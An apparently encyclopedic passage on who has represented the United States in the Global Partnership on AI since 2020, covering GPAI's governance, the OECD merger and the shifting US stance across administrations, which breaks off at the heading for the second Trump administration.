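# US representatives to the Global Partnership on AI since 2020

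## What the Global Partnership on AI is and who represents a member country

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body through which member countries study artificial intelligence (AI) and share policy advice. The United States, 13 other countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the combined body kept the GPAI name. It produces reports, datasets, software tools and ministerial declarations, none of which bind governments or companies.

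Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which applied until the merger, membership and participation "do not entail any legally binding rights or obligations". A member could leave by sending a letter to the secretariat. The most severe penalty was expulsion, by a two-thirds vote of ministers, for acting against the values all members had accepted. The merger added no power to compel members. Members also ruled out any work on national defence, and wanted GPAI to help put existing principles into practice rather than draft new ones.

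GPAI's current work includes an online tracker of public policies on AI, live data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, and a catalogue of tools for making AI systems trustworthy, according to the co-chairs' summary of the ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). GPAI also works on the reporting framework for a voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 G7 initiative.

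### Origin and principles

The idea for the Global Partnership on AI came from Canada and France. On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit, the Canadian innovation minister Navdeep Bains and the French research minister Frédérique Vidal called for an international study group on AI in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wanted the group to include government experts, scientists, companies and civil society, and to work independently with the support of a small permanent structure. By December the study group had become a proposed International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel's main task was to write reports and assessments at its members' request.

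France and Canada then tried to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7", as Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, said in May 2019 in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019). The United States stayed out at first but dropped its boycott in time for the launch, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*.

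The plan had changed somewhat by the time of the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which the founders emphasised applied projects and closing the gap between theory and practice. They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked the experts to look first at uses of AI against COVID-19. The OECD agreed to host the secretariat in Paris.

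The founders also tied GPAI to the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding standard for trustworthy AI that the OECD adopted in May 2019. An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, abbreviated AIGO, did the preparatory work for the principles at four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. In 2022 the OECD reused the abbreviation for its Working Party on AI Governance, a standing body of government delegates, so the two groups are easy to confuse in lists of names.

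One part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is for "AI actors", the organisations and people who build, deploy or run AI systems. The OECD asks them to pursue benefits for people and the planet, and to respect human rights, privacy and the rule of law. They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. Systems should be secure and safe, and in May 2024 the OECD added that there should be ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. AI actors should also be accountable for how their systems work, which includes keeping data and decisions traceable and managing risk for as long as the system is in use.

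Under a separate part, governments should invest in research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, and adapt regulation so that trustworthy systems can move from the laboratory into use. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market and cooperate across borders, for example on technical standards. The 2024 revision added misinformation and environmental sustainability. A government that adheres to the principles makes a political commitment that no court enforces, though the other adherents expect it to do its best.

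### Who speaks for a country

GPAI's rules have never provided for a "US representative to GPAI" or an equivalent post for any other member. Each government decides whom to send to which meeting and takes part at several levels at once. The merger changed the names of these levels and some of their powers.

| Level | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Ministerial Council, once a year | Council, normally once a year | A minister or other head of delegation from each member |
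| Officials | Executive Council, three times a year | Plenary, at least twice a year | Officials from each member |
| Steering | Steering Committee | Steering Group | Officials from some members, with experts or outside groups |
| Experts | Multistakeholder Expert Group and its working groups | Expert community | Specialists from government, business, research and civil society |

At the top level, the 2022 terms called for a minister, a deputy minister or someone of equivalent rank. In practice, a government may send another official as head of delegation, the person who speaks for the country at that meeting. The Council held its first regular meeting after the merger in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. The OECD's *GPAI Ministerial Council and Adoption of the Declaration* (2024) limited attendance to ministers or heads of delegation, each with one companion. GPAI's summary record (2025) described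 the meeting as hybrid, with some participants on Zoom, so a head of delegation did not have to travel to Serbia.

Officials do most of the regular work. The Executive Council approved budgets and work plans and appointed the experts. The Plenary has since taken over as the main working body. It adopts the work programme, approves publications and decides on new members. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), the concept note that established the new structure, also opened the Plenary to observers from business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, who may speak but have no part in decisions.

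A seat on the steering body is a limited sign of a country's influence. The old Steering Committee had seats for six governments and six experts. Its government participants had to gather and represent the views of all members, so an American official there was not formally speaking for Washington alone. In mid-2024 the United States held one of the government seats and also sat on the bureau, or steering board, of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. Only Japan and the United Kingdom also sat on both. The new Steering Group, which included the members of both bodies for the rest of 2024, prepares proposals for the Plenary but makes no decisions itself. The concept note lists the countries that held these seats but not the officials who represented them.

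The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on technology and has coordinated AI work across federal agencies, while the State Department deals with foreign governments and international organisations. The Commerce Department brings in outside expertise, and set up a committee whose duties include advising on AI cooperation with other countries, according to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*. The State Department has a senior post for this field, the US Coordinator for International Communications and Information Policy, which Ambassador Stephen Lang held when he was a panellist at the Atlantic Council's *An allied approach in the age of AI*.

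Lower-ranking officials rarely appear in the news. One was Mohammed Motiwala, whose State Department title was Multilateral Engagement Officer, OECD and GPAI. The OECD's undated profile page, *Mohammed Motiwala*, also lists him as part of AIGO. This must refer to the later working party rather than the expert group of 2018–19, because GPAI did not yet exist when the expert group met. His title is good evidence that handling GPAI was part of his job, but it does not establish that he led a delegation or spoke at any particular meeting.

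Evidence of that second kind is scarce, partly by design. The 2022 terms allowed GPAI to publish summaries of discussions "without attributing remarks to participants where appropriate". The co-chairs' statement from New Delhi in February 2026 also attributes every point to "Ministers and Heads of Delegation" as a group. The membership list doesn't show who spoke for a country, or whether anyone did.

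### Why experts are not delegates

Many Americans have worked on GPAI projects without representing the United States. Under GPAI's 2022 terms, a member could nominate up to three experts, and other specialists could nominate themselves. The Executive Council appointed experts for three years on the Steering Committee's recommendation. They served as individuals, represented neither a country nor an employer, and did not need to be citizens of a member country. GPAI gave the same explanation to prospective experts on its first website.

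Experts alone were responsible for their working groups' reports, and each publication had to carry a disclaimer stating whose views it contained. A report by an American professor whom the US government had nominated was therefore not a statement of US policy, though the nomination does show whom an administration thought worth sending.

The distinction between experts and government representatives has become less clear since the merger. GPAI combined its own experts with the OECD's network to form a single expert community, which now has over 500 people. Members nominate experts, the secretariat can invite more, and there are no fixed terms. Some of the experts are government officials, often the people in charge of their country's AI strategy. The OECD, for example, also lists Motiwala in its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. Such an official may give technical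 advice in an expert group and speak for the government in the Plenary, so whether the official represents the government depends on the meeting.

### What consensus gives a member

Before July 2024, a single country could rarely block a GPAI decision. The Council took most decisions by a two-thirds majority and voted only if a member objected. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, the members were 28 countries and the European Union. If all 29 voted, ten had to vote against a proposal to defeat it. The one exception was that a single member's objection could stop a support centre for the experts from collaborating with outsiders if the collaboration involved funding or other significant support.

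Since the merger, the Plenary has decided by consensus, either in session or in writing. A proposal fails if even one member maintains its objection. Any member country, including the United States, can therefore keep out a new member, prevent a report from appearing under the GPAI and OECD logos, or hold up the work programme and the choice of chair.

That gives a government considerable power to limit what GPAI does, but much less to expand it, because a member cannot oblige the others to take up its ideas. Some activities also need no formal approval from members. The secretariat need only inform the Plenary of events such as workshops and ask for members' input on databases. Experts can also run projects outside the official programme under a related brand. Members have three weeks to comment on these, but GPAI's concept note gives them no vote on the result.

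A member seldom needs to use a veto, because drafts go to the Plenary for comment before approval and a government can ask for changes at that stage without leaving much trace. In the concept note, for example, the secretariat added clarifications on the equal standing of members and on control of the budget "at the request of a member", without naming the country. This limits how fully anyone can reconstruct what the United States did inside GPAI, since the most effective interventions may never have become public.

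### Membership today

When GPAI and the OECD joined forces, the new partnership had 44 member countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore (OECD, 2024). Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD's account of its AI work. By July 2026 the partnership had 46 member countries and the European Union. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists the United States as a member. China is not a member.

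A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate competent experts. The existing members judge, again by consensus, whether a candidate meets these conditions, so the United States did not block the two newest members.

Membership costs the United States little. Members used to split the cost of the secretariat equally, each paying about 54,000 euros a year. The money now comes mainly from the OECD's core budget, to which every OECD country already contributes. Only members outside the OECD pay a separate fee, initially 20,000 euros a year.

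## The first Trump administration: refusal, then founding membership in 2020

Donald Trump's first administration helped write the OECD AI Principles and endorsed them in May 2019, but it refused to join the partnership that Canada and France were building. By January 2020 the United States was the only G7 country still outside it. The United States dropped its objections four months later and became a founding member of GPAI in June 2020.

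### American officials and the OECD principles

Three federal officials sat in the expert group that prepared the principles in 2018–19, according to the OECD's list of participants. Adam Murray was an international affairs officer in the State Department's Office of International Communications and Information Policy. Fiona Alexander was an associate administrator at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. Jim Kurose ran computer science at the National Science Foundation and was also assistant director for AI at OSTP. He and a French researcher, Nozha Boujemaa, moderated the subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. People from Microsoft, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took part, but the OECD listed them as business representatives or invited experts, not as part of the US delegation.

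Michael Kratsios announced American support for the OECD's AI principles in a speech at the organisation in Paris on 21 May 2019, the day before it unveiled them. The White House listed him as Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy, but MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* already called him chief technology officer, the post from which he later took the United States into GPAI. He had previously worked for Thiel Capital, investor Peter Thiel's fund, and had led US delegations to two G7 technology meetings and one G20 technology meeting.

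In the extract that the White House published, Kratsios said that America and like-minded democracies were committing to common AI principles for the first time in history. In the full speech, available on LittleSis, an online database about powerful people, he said that the United States had helped to draft the principles, and he praised them for favouring "flexible, light touch policy environments". He also warned that "a rush to impose onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand America's competitive edge to authoritarian governments. He argued that governments should base regulation on evidence, which they could gather only if they let companies innovate first.

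Seen this way, endorsing the principles and refusing the partnership were less contradictory than they look. The administration accepted international cooperation on AI as long as it produced little regulation, and it trusted the OECD to keep to that. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, wrote that many groups were working on AI policy, but that the OECD's members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and that the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" there. She did not mention the Canadian and French plan. The United States also had aims besides light regulation. OECD officials told the National Observer (2019) that it was among the signatories keen for the text to reinforce democratic values centred on human rights.

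### The case for staying out

On 15 May 2019, six days before Kratsios's speech, the G7's digital ministers met in Paris and discussed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, as the partnership was then called. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union expressed interest in it. The United States took part in the meeting but is not on that list.

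The next day, the Government of Canada announced that it and France planned to launch the panel formally at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. They missed that date but continued without the United States. In October 2019, French President Emmanuel Macron announced that the panel, renamed the Global Partnership, would have a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal.

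Lynne Parker, the deputy US chief technology officer, explained the refusal in the WIRED article *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020). "Our concerns are that the group could be too heavy-handed," she said. She thought it unethical to hold back AI so much that nobody wanted to use it. She also thought the partnership would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that she considered not too restrictive.

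The plans gave her some reason to worry about regulation. Under the 2018 mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel was to carry out analysis "in order to guide AI policy development", and in May 2019 Canada still wanted it to help coordinate AI policy between countries. An administration that opposed new rules could reasonably expect such a body to recommend some.

The obvious reply, as Simonite pointed out, was that the partnership could not regulate companies and its advice would not bind any government. France and Canada also had an answer to the objection about duplication, because by then they intended the OECD to support the partnership and the two to complement each other.

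Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University in Boston, reached the opposite conclusion from Parker. She told the Associated Press that staying out would not necessarily spare the big US technology companies from regulations developed by the rest of the G7, because those companies work all over the world. Even nonbinding advice can influence the laws that other governments write, so if she was right, the United States could lose influence over rules that its companies still had to follow.

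Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs, raised the matter with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019. He told WIRED that he sympathised with American fears about slowing down technology companies, but that harmful uses of AI could spread without international coordination, citing China's use of facial recognition to strengthen its security apparatus. He said western countries needed "some rules that must be common" if they did not want a Chinese model of population control.

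O's argument also had a weakness, because a partnership too weak to threaten American companies could not stop a government from buying Chinese surveillance systems. Joining could hurt China's position only indirectly, if working together helped democracies persuade other countries to follow their example. Neither O nor the Americans offered evidence that it would.

### From announcement to founding, May and June 2020

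The United States held the G7 presidency in 2020, so US officials led the meeting at which it dropped its opposition. The reversal became public on 27 May, the day before the meeting. Kratsios, by then chief technology officer, explained it in Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) and in an article for the *Wall Street Journal*. In the extract from that article on the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) page, he wrote that the G7 technology ministers would agree the next day to launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries".

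The ministers met online on 28 May. Kratsios led the meeting with Kelvin Droegemeier, Trump's science adviser and the director of OSTP. Most of their business concerned COVID-19. Launching GPAI was one of five items in their declaration, which the G7 (2020) published that day. The other four dealt with research priorities, open data, high-performance computing, and broadband and digital services.

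Kratsios made the public case for GPAI. Droegemeier's part in the decision is harder to establish. He co-led the meeting, but FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery* quoted him on overcoming the pandemic through shared research.

On 15 June the 15 founding members issued their joint statement in the names of governments. It lists no individual signatories, so it does not identify an American official who signed for the United States. The European Union had not yet finished its formal accession, and the OECD was still in the last stages of setting up the secretariat.

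Some writers date the start of GPAI to May and others to June because the G7 announced the launch before the full membership carried it out. Global Government Forum dated the formal launch to 28 May, but Kratsios told Fox News that day that the organisation would officially launch in several weeks. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* describes an agreement among the G7 in May and a launch by all 15 members in June. The United States therefore committed itself on 28 May and became a founding member on 15 June.

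The White House soon presented GPAI as an American achievement. On an AI policy page from September 2020 or later, it listed the launch under "International Leadership on AI" and credited the United States with leading the G7 meeting, without mentioning that the country had refused to join for a year.

### Kratsios's argument about China

Kratsios admitted to Bloomberg that the administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements, but he considered this one important as a check on China. In the *Wall Street Journal* he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish people who criticised its response to the pandemic. He also objected to software that gave citizens colour codes to determine who could move freely and who had to quarantine. He argued that the pandemic had left countries with a stark choice between AI that respected rights and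 AI that served repression.

Kratsios was also worried about technical standards. Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and he wanted the United States to "push back". A company whose design becomes the standard has an advantage in selling its equipment abroad. In 2019 he had warned that adopting Chinese standards in AI and 5G mobile networks risked repeating the mistakes he believed countries had made when China joined the World Trade Organization.

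Kratsios took American 5G policy as his model. In 2019, the United States and 31 other countries had met in Prague and agreed on security recommendations that included warnings about unnamed foreign suppliers. Most observers took these to be the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Kratsios told Bloomberg that the 5G and AI initiatives both aimed to limit Chinese companies seeking to expand abroad. He told Fox News that China could not join GPAI because it did not meet the standards of the group's principles.

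The comparison with Prague is limited because the 5G recommendations gave governments specific grounds for excluding a supplier, whereas GPAI was going to study AI and run projects. Kratsios was also asking GPAI to help in a contest over technical standards while insisting that it would not set any. At most, it could help democracies agree on a position that they would then have to defend at the United Nations agency.

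### Did China decide it, or did the design change?

Much of the press coverage attributed the reversal to China. Global Government Forum wrote that American officials had apparently concluded that refusing to join would give China too much influence in the group. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's statement that China would not be able to join. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) suggested that the United States had heeded Cédric O's warning. But when Kratsios agreed to join, he expected the group to make none of the common rules that O wanted.

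The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because the administration had been making the same argument about China while it refused to join. In November 2019, MeriTalk (2019) reported from a conference in Portugal that Kratsios had urged the United States and its allies to cooperate on AI and 5G against China's authoritarian aims. Two days after Simonite published Parker's objections to GPAI, Kratsios (2020) wrote in *AI That Reflects American Values* of growing concern about "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere".

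It may have become more urgent. Kratsios said the pandemic had made it so, and Bloomberg noted that tensions had risen further that week over China's security law for Hong Kong. The US presidency of the G7 probably mattered too. In his article, Kratsios called it "a critical opportunity to shape the evolution of AI", and the US would have had difficulty using that opportunity as the only G7 member refusing to join the partnership.

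Kratsios's second explanation was that the United States had changed the partnership before joining it. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Press Trust of India, that a year of negotiation and changes to the group's scope had persuaded the administration. He said the Americans had taken great pains to establish that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He told Fox News that the earlier plan focused too much on regulation and too little on research, development and commercialisation.

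The founding documents partly support him. In May 2019 Canada and France published a draft declaration listing ten shared values, including bridging digital divides and aligning AI with the United Nations' goals for sustainable development. In June 2020 the founders made three choices that suited the administration. They referred to the OECD's recommendation, which the United States had helped to write, instead of the ten values. They replaced the general aim of guiding policy development with research and applied projects, and they assigned one of the four working groups to innovation and commercialisation.

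Washington may not have been responsible for every change. Canada and France published their draft declaration before the OECD adopted its principles, so they could hardly have based it on those principles. Macron announced the OECD secretariat seven months before the United States joined, and Parker was still complaining about duplication after the announcement. Much also stayed the same. The panel planned in 2018 was meant to produce reports and assessments, not regulations, and the founders of 2020 kept its commitment to human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth almost word for word. The November 2022 version of GPAI's terms of reference puts applied work ahead of new norms, as Kratsios wanted, but it cannot show what he obtained in 2020.

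The two explanations together account for the reversal better than either does alone. Rivalry with China gave the administration a reason to want an alliance of democracies on AI, and the narrower design made GPAI an acceptable place for one. It is uncertain how much each mattered, because both accounts come mainly from Kratsios, who had good reason to present a reversal as a negotiating success. The public documents do not show which changes the Americans asked for.

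### The Montreal summit of December 2020

Canada hosted GPAI's first summit online on 3 and 4 December 2020. More than 200 experts took part, along with 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. GPAI had 14 member countries at the time, so at least five sent nobody at that level. The article does not list the nine countries, so it is unclear whether the United States was one of them.

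The GPAI Council also met for the first time, on 4 December. India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* names Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, as well as the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and Macron, who opened the meeting. The Italian Government's *Minister Pisano participated in the first international meeting of GPAI* (2020) adds the Italian innovation minister, Paola Pisano, and lists the United States only as a member. In *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau* (2020), on GPAI's page for the summit, Trudeau thanked "all the ministers and officials in this meeting" without naming any Americans.

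No American representative appears in any of these accounts. There is no documentary basis for naming Kratsios, Droegemeier or anyone else as the US head of delegation at Montreal, although Kratsios would be the natural guess because of his part in the launch.

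## The Biden administration: its delegates and the 2024 merger with the OECD

Joe Biden's administration inherited the US seat in GPAI in January 2021 and kept it throughout its term. Its officials regarded the OECD as the best place for international talks on AI policy, and in July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. The only American named in published records as leading a delegation to GPAI in these years is Ambassador Stephen Lang of the State Department, who led one in Belgrade in December 2024.

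### The case for working through the OECD

*The United States works with domestic and international AI communities*, an article by Sam Schofield and other Commerce Department officials on the OECD's AI policy website, explains the administration's approach. The OECD's page on Schofield, a senior policy adviser at the department's International Trade Administration, dates the article to 20 December 2023. The article calls the OECD the United States' "preferred international venue for discussions around AI policymaking" and also mentions the G7, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. It does not discuss GPAI, although GPAI's ministers had met in New Delhi a week earlier.

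The Commerce officials argued mainly on commercial grounds. Many governments were writing rules for AI, and a company selling worldwide would have to satisfy all of them, so the officials wanted "interoperable" rules, similar enough for a company to meet them without starting again in each country. In autumn 2022 the International Trade Administration had asked businesses about foreign AI policies, and 20 US industry associations replied. They wanted governments to avoid laws that hindered AI development across borders, and warned that limits on moving data and differing pre-sale tests were hardest on small companies.

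The OECD gave American officials a chance to influence such rules early. It had just updated its definition of an "AI system", which the Commerce officials described as a building block for laws and regulations. If several countries use the same definition, a company can at least tell which of its products their laws cover. Three Commerce agencies took part in the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance: the International Trade Administration, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops methods for testing AI.

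The first Trump administration had also preferred the OECD, because it expected light regulation there. Biden's officials wanted governments to do more. His executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to give the government information about their most advanced models. Abroad, though, the department mostly promoted voluntary measures, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks and the commitments that 15 US companies had made to the White House.

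The State Department put more weight on rivalry with authoritarian governments. "When the United States pulls back, our adversaries fill that void," Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador in charge of its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, told senators in November 2023, according to the transcript of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). His prepared statement named the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations as places where the department worked on AI, but not GPAI. In May 2024 the department made the same argument in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), while admitting that progress in international bodies could be "slow and incremental". A passage of the strategy, reposted as *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, does list GPAI, along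 with the G7, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO.

The warning about adversaries fits the United Nations better than GPAI, because China is not a member of GPAI and could not fill a gap the United States left there. The commercial argument applies to GPAI more directly, because other members' rules affect American companies whether or not an American is present when those governments compare their plans.

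### Who led the US delegations

GPAI held five summits during Biden's presidency. For four of them, no document found so far names the American head of delegation.

| Summit | US head of delegation | Evidence that the US took part |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, November 2021 | None found | Inconclusive: 18 member countries sent representatives |
| Tokyo, November 2022 | None found | Strong: the host counted every member country |
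| New Delhi, December 2023 | None found | Indirect: all members agreed to the declaration |
| New Delhi, July 2024 | None found | Indirect: ministers issued a joint declaration |
| Belgrade, December 2024 | Ambassador Stephen Lang, State Department | Direct: his name is on the list of heads of delegation |

The figure of 18 countries for Paris comes from the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). It does not show whether the United States was one of them.

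The evidence for Tokyo is better. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) reports that 24 countries and the European Union took part in the ministerial meeting. GPAI had exactly 24 member countries until it admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye at that meeting, so the United States almost certainly had a delegation there, in person or online. The ministry's Japanese slides, *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), name the Canadian and Slovenian ministers and say that France, India, Brazil, Singapore, Czechia and others sent ministers or vice-ministers. The slides do not name the United States, which suggests that it sent someone less senior, but their list is incomplete.

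In December 2023 all 29 members agreed to the New Delhi declaration after a four-hour discussion, according to Jain in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*. The United States was therefore a party to the text, but this does not identify the official who agreed to it. The GPAI (2024) declaration from the second New Delhi meeting is written on behalf of "Ministers" in general.

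A full list of heads of delegation exists only for Belgrade. It is in an annex to GPAI's summary record of the Council meeting on 4 December 2024, which lists "H.E. Stephan Lang" as the confirmed head of delegation for the United States. The annex marks those who joined online, and Lang is not marked, so he probably attended in person. The OECD's speaker page for the summit, *Stephan Lang*, uses the same spelling, but the Atlantic Council lists him as Stephen Lang, with the same State Department title.

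Lang was a diplomat who had run two communications policy offices at the State Department between 2015 and 2018, one for relations with individual countries and regions and the other for multilateral bodies. He headed economic affairs at the US embassy in Tokyo from 2020 to 2022. In November 2022 he became deputy assistant secretary for international information and communications policy, and on 14 May 2024 the Senate confirmed him as US coordinator for the same field, with the rank of ambassador. He may well have dealt with GPAI before Belgrade, but there is no record of him at an earlier summit.

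### Working-level officials and experts

Adam Murray worked in the same part of the State Department. He had served in the OECD's expert group on the AI Principles and at the US delegation to the OECD in Paris. In July 2019 MeriTalk reported that he represented the United States at the OECD. The OECD's undated *Adam Murray* page carries the label "GPAI" and describes him as a former participant in ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts. The label connects him with GPAI, most likely at working level, but does not give him a title there or show that he spoke for the United States at a summit.

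The profile of Mohammed Motiwala, the State Department officer whose job title included GPAI, is also undated, so it does not show whether he held the post under Biden. Schofield's role is clearer but was on the OECD side, where he served on the US delegations to the digital economy committee and two of its working parties, including the one on AI governance.

Every GPAI member could nominate experts, but no available document names one whom the United States nominated in these years. American employers in lists of participants do not identify them, because experts could also nominate themselves. Marc-Etienne Ouimette of Amazon Web Services, for example, helped to organise an experts' session on technical standards at the Tokyo summit, but his job at an American company does not show that the United States nominated him.

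### The State Department and the White House

In 2020, two White House technology officials, Lynne Parker and Michael Kratsios, spoke publicly about GPAI for the United States. Under Biden, every official with a documented link to GPAI came from the State Department.

Parker later directed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office at OSTP. The OECD's *Lynne Parker* page lists her White House posts and a June 2020 article on American AI strategy, but no role in GPAI. Alondra Nelson and Arati Prabhakar led OSTP under Biden, but none of the documents found shows either of them at a GPAI meeting.

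This division of labour matches how the departments described their own roles. In its 2024 strategy, the US State Department said it would lead federal agencies' work on digital diplomacy. The Commerce officials wrote that their department would expand international work on AI together with the State Department. Fick told senators that his team led American diplomacy on technology.

Still, only one of the five heads of delegation is known, which is a small sample. An OSTP official could have led the delegation to Paris or Tokyo without any public record of it, and OSTP could have written the instructions for the diplomat who went to Belgrade. The documents indicate that the State Department handled GPAI's regular business by the end of Biden's term, but they do not show who in Washington set US goals for it.

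### How the merger came about

The overlap between GPAI and the OECD, one of Parker's objections in 2020, grew when the OECD set up its Working Party on AI Governance in 2022. In their Tokyo declaration, GPAI (2022), GPAI's ministers said that the new working party "complements GPAI's project-based approach" and encouraged members to help pay for GPAI's secretariat and a proposed common fund for projects.

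An expiring agreement forced a decision. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to expire in December 2023. Members tried for part of that year to negotiate a new one but failed. GPAI's concept note on the merger does not explain why. Members then extended the existing memorandum by six months, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to agree on a lasting arrangement.

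At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, ministers welcomed India's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. It began with 18 interested members, whom the concept note does not list, and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council, the body of officials that then ran GPAI, a choice:

- keep GPAI's existing structure but move its secretariat out of the OECD, or
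- create a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The first option would have kept GPAI separate but left members less than four months to find a new home for the secretariat. The Executive Council chose the joint body at the same meeting. It asked the working group to preserve GPAI's name and identity, include a wide range of countries, make sure the new body served its members, and keep the experts closely involved.

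Officials approved a draft on 4 June on condition that it explained more clearly the role of the three centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo that support the experts. They approved the final version on 26 June and sent it to ministers. The merger would go ahead unless a minister commented by 28 June. The old hosting arrangement ran out on 30 June, and ministers announced the new partnership in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

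This procedure makes the American position hard to find, because a government could approve the merger by staying silent. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said publicly that Australia had supported it, but no comparable American statement is known. The Commerce Department's preference for the OECD makes US support likely, and the merger dealt with the duplication that Parker had complained about. But Commerce officials expressed that preference six months before the decision and without mentioning GPAI, so it does not show how the United States acted in the negotiations.

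### What changed for the United States

GPAI expected to save money by no longer having a secretariat that overlapped with the OECD's. At the old rate of 54,000 euros a year, separate contributions would have totaled almost 1.6 million euros annually if all 29 members paid. At the new rate of 20,000 euros a year for the six members outside the OECD, they would total 120,000 euros. The United States no longer pays separately but still helps to fund GPAI through the OECD's core budget. The published terms do not show whether it pays less overall.

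Before the merger, the United States sat on GPAI's Steering Committee with India, Japan, Serbia and the United Kingdom, and on the bureau of the OECD's working party with 13 other members. The merger combined the two groups into a Steering Group with 16 government members, including the European Union, on which the United States had one seat. From 2025 the Plenary was to choose the group each year.

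This formally reduced American influence, but probably only slightly, because the United States gained a veto in the Plenary, where members make the decisions. The 16 countries that entered GPAI through the merger were also familiar partners, as all were OECD members with which American officials already worked on AI policy.

The merger also tied GPAI more closely to the OECD AI Principles. GPAI had previously kept its own copy of them in an annex to its terms of reference, and a country could accept that copy without adhering to the OECD's text. The new partnership is based on the OECD's recommendation itself, which OECD governments had updated in May 2024. As an OECD member, the United States has a say in any further changes. We found no document showing what it asked for in the 2024 update.

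### The worry about independence

The obvious objection to the merger was that GPAI would become just another part of the OECD. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), its members had promised to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". They recalled this promise in the July 2024 declaration that announced the merger.

They answered the objection by saying that GPAI would keep its name and that all members would have equal rights, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. Under the concept note, these rights cover discussions, decisions and the admission of new members, and secretariat jobs would be open to citizens of every member country. Experts could also continue to run projects outside the official programme.

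These guarantees protect members from unequal treatment inside GPAI, but they do not make GPAI independent of the OECD. The secretariat works at the OECD under its financial and procedural rules. Members approve GPAI's budget together, but that budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD countries adopt. Countries such as India and Brazil therefore had more reason to worry than the United States, which is a member of both GPAI and the OECD.

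In February 2026 GPAI's ministers and heads of delegation praised "the success of the integrated partnership", according to GPAI's summary of their meeting. Their own governments had made this arrangement, and their praise does not show whether a separate GPAI would have done better.

### The Belgrade Council

The Belgrade meeting was the Council's last under Biden. Delegations reached consensus on a declaration, but one delegation needed more time to obtain its government's internal approval. The Council agreed that the declaration would count as adopted only when every delegation had obtained that approval.

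There was also a suggestion to mention UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which ministers had reaffirmed in New Delhi five months earlier. The chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, kept to the negotiated text because not all members agreed to the addition. Another delegation stated in writing how it understood the declaration's references to gender.

GPAI's record shows that Lang headed the American delegation, but it does not identify which countries made these interventions, so there is no basis for attributing any of them to him.

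## The second Trump administration: membership kept, global governance rejected

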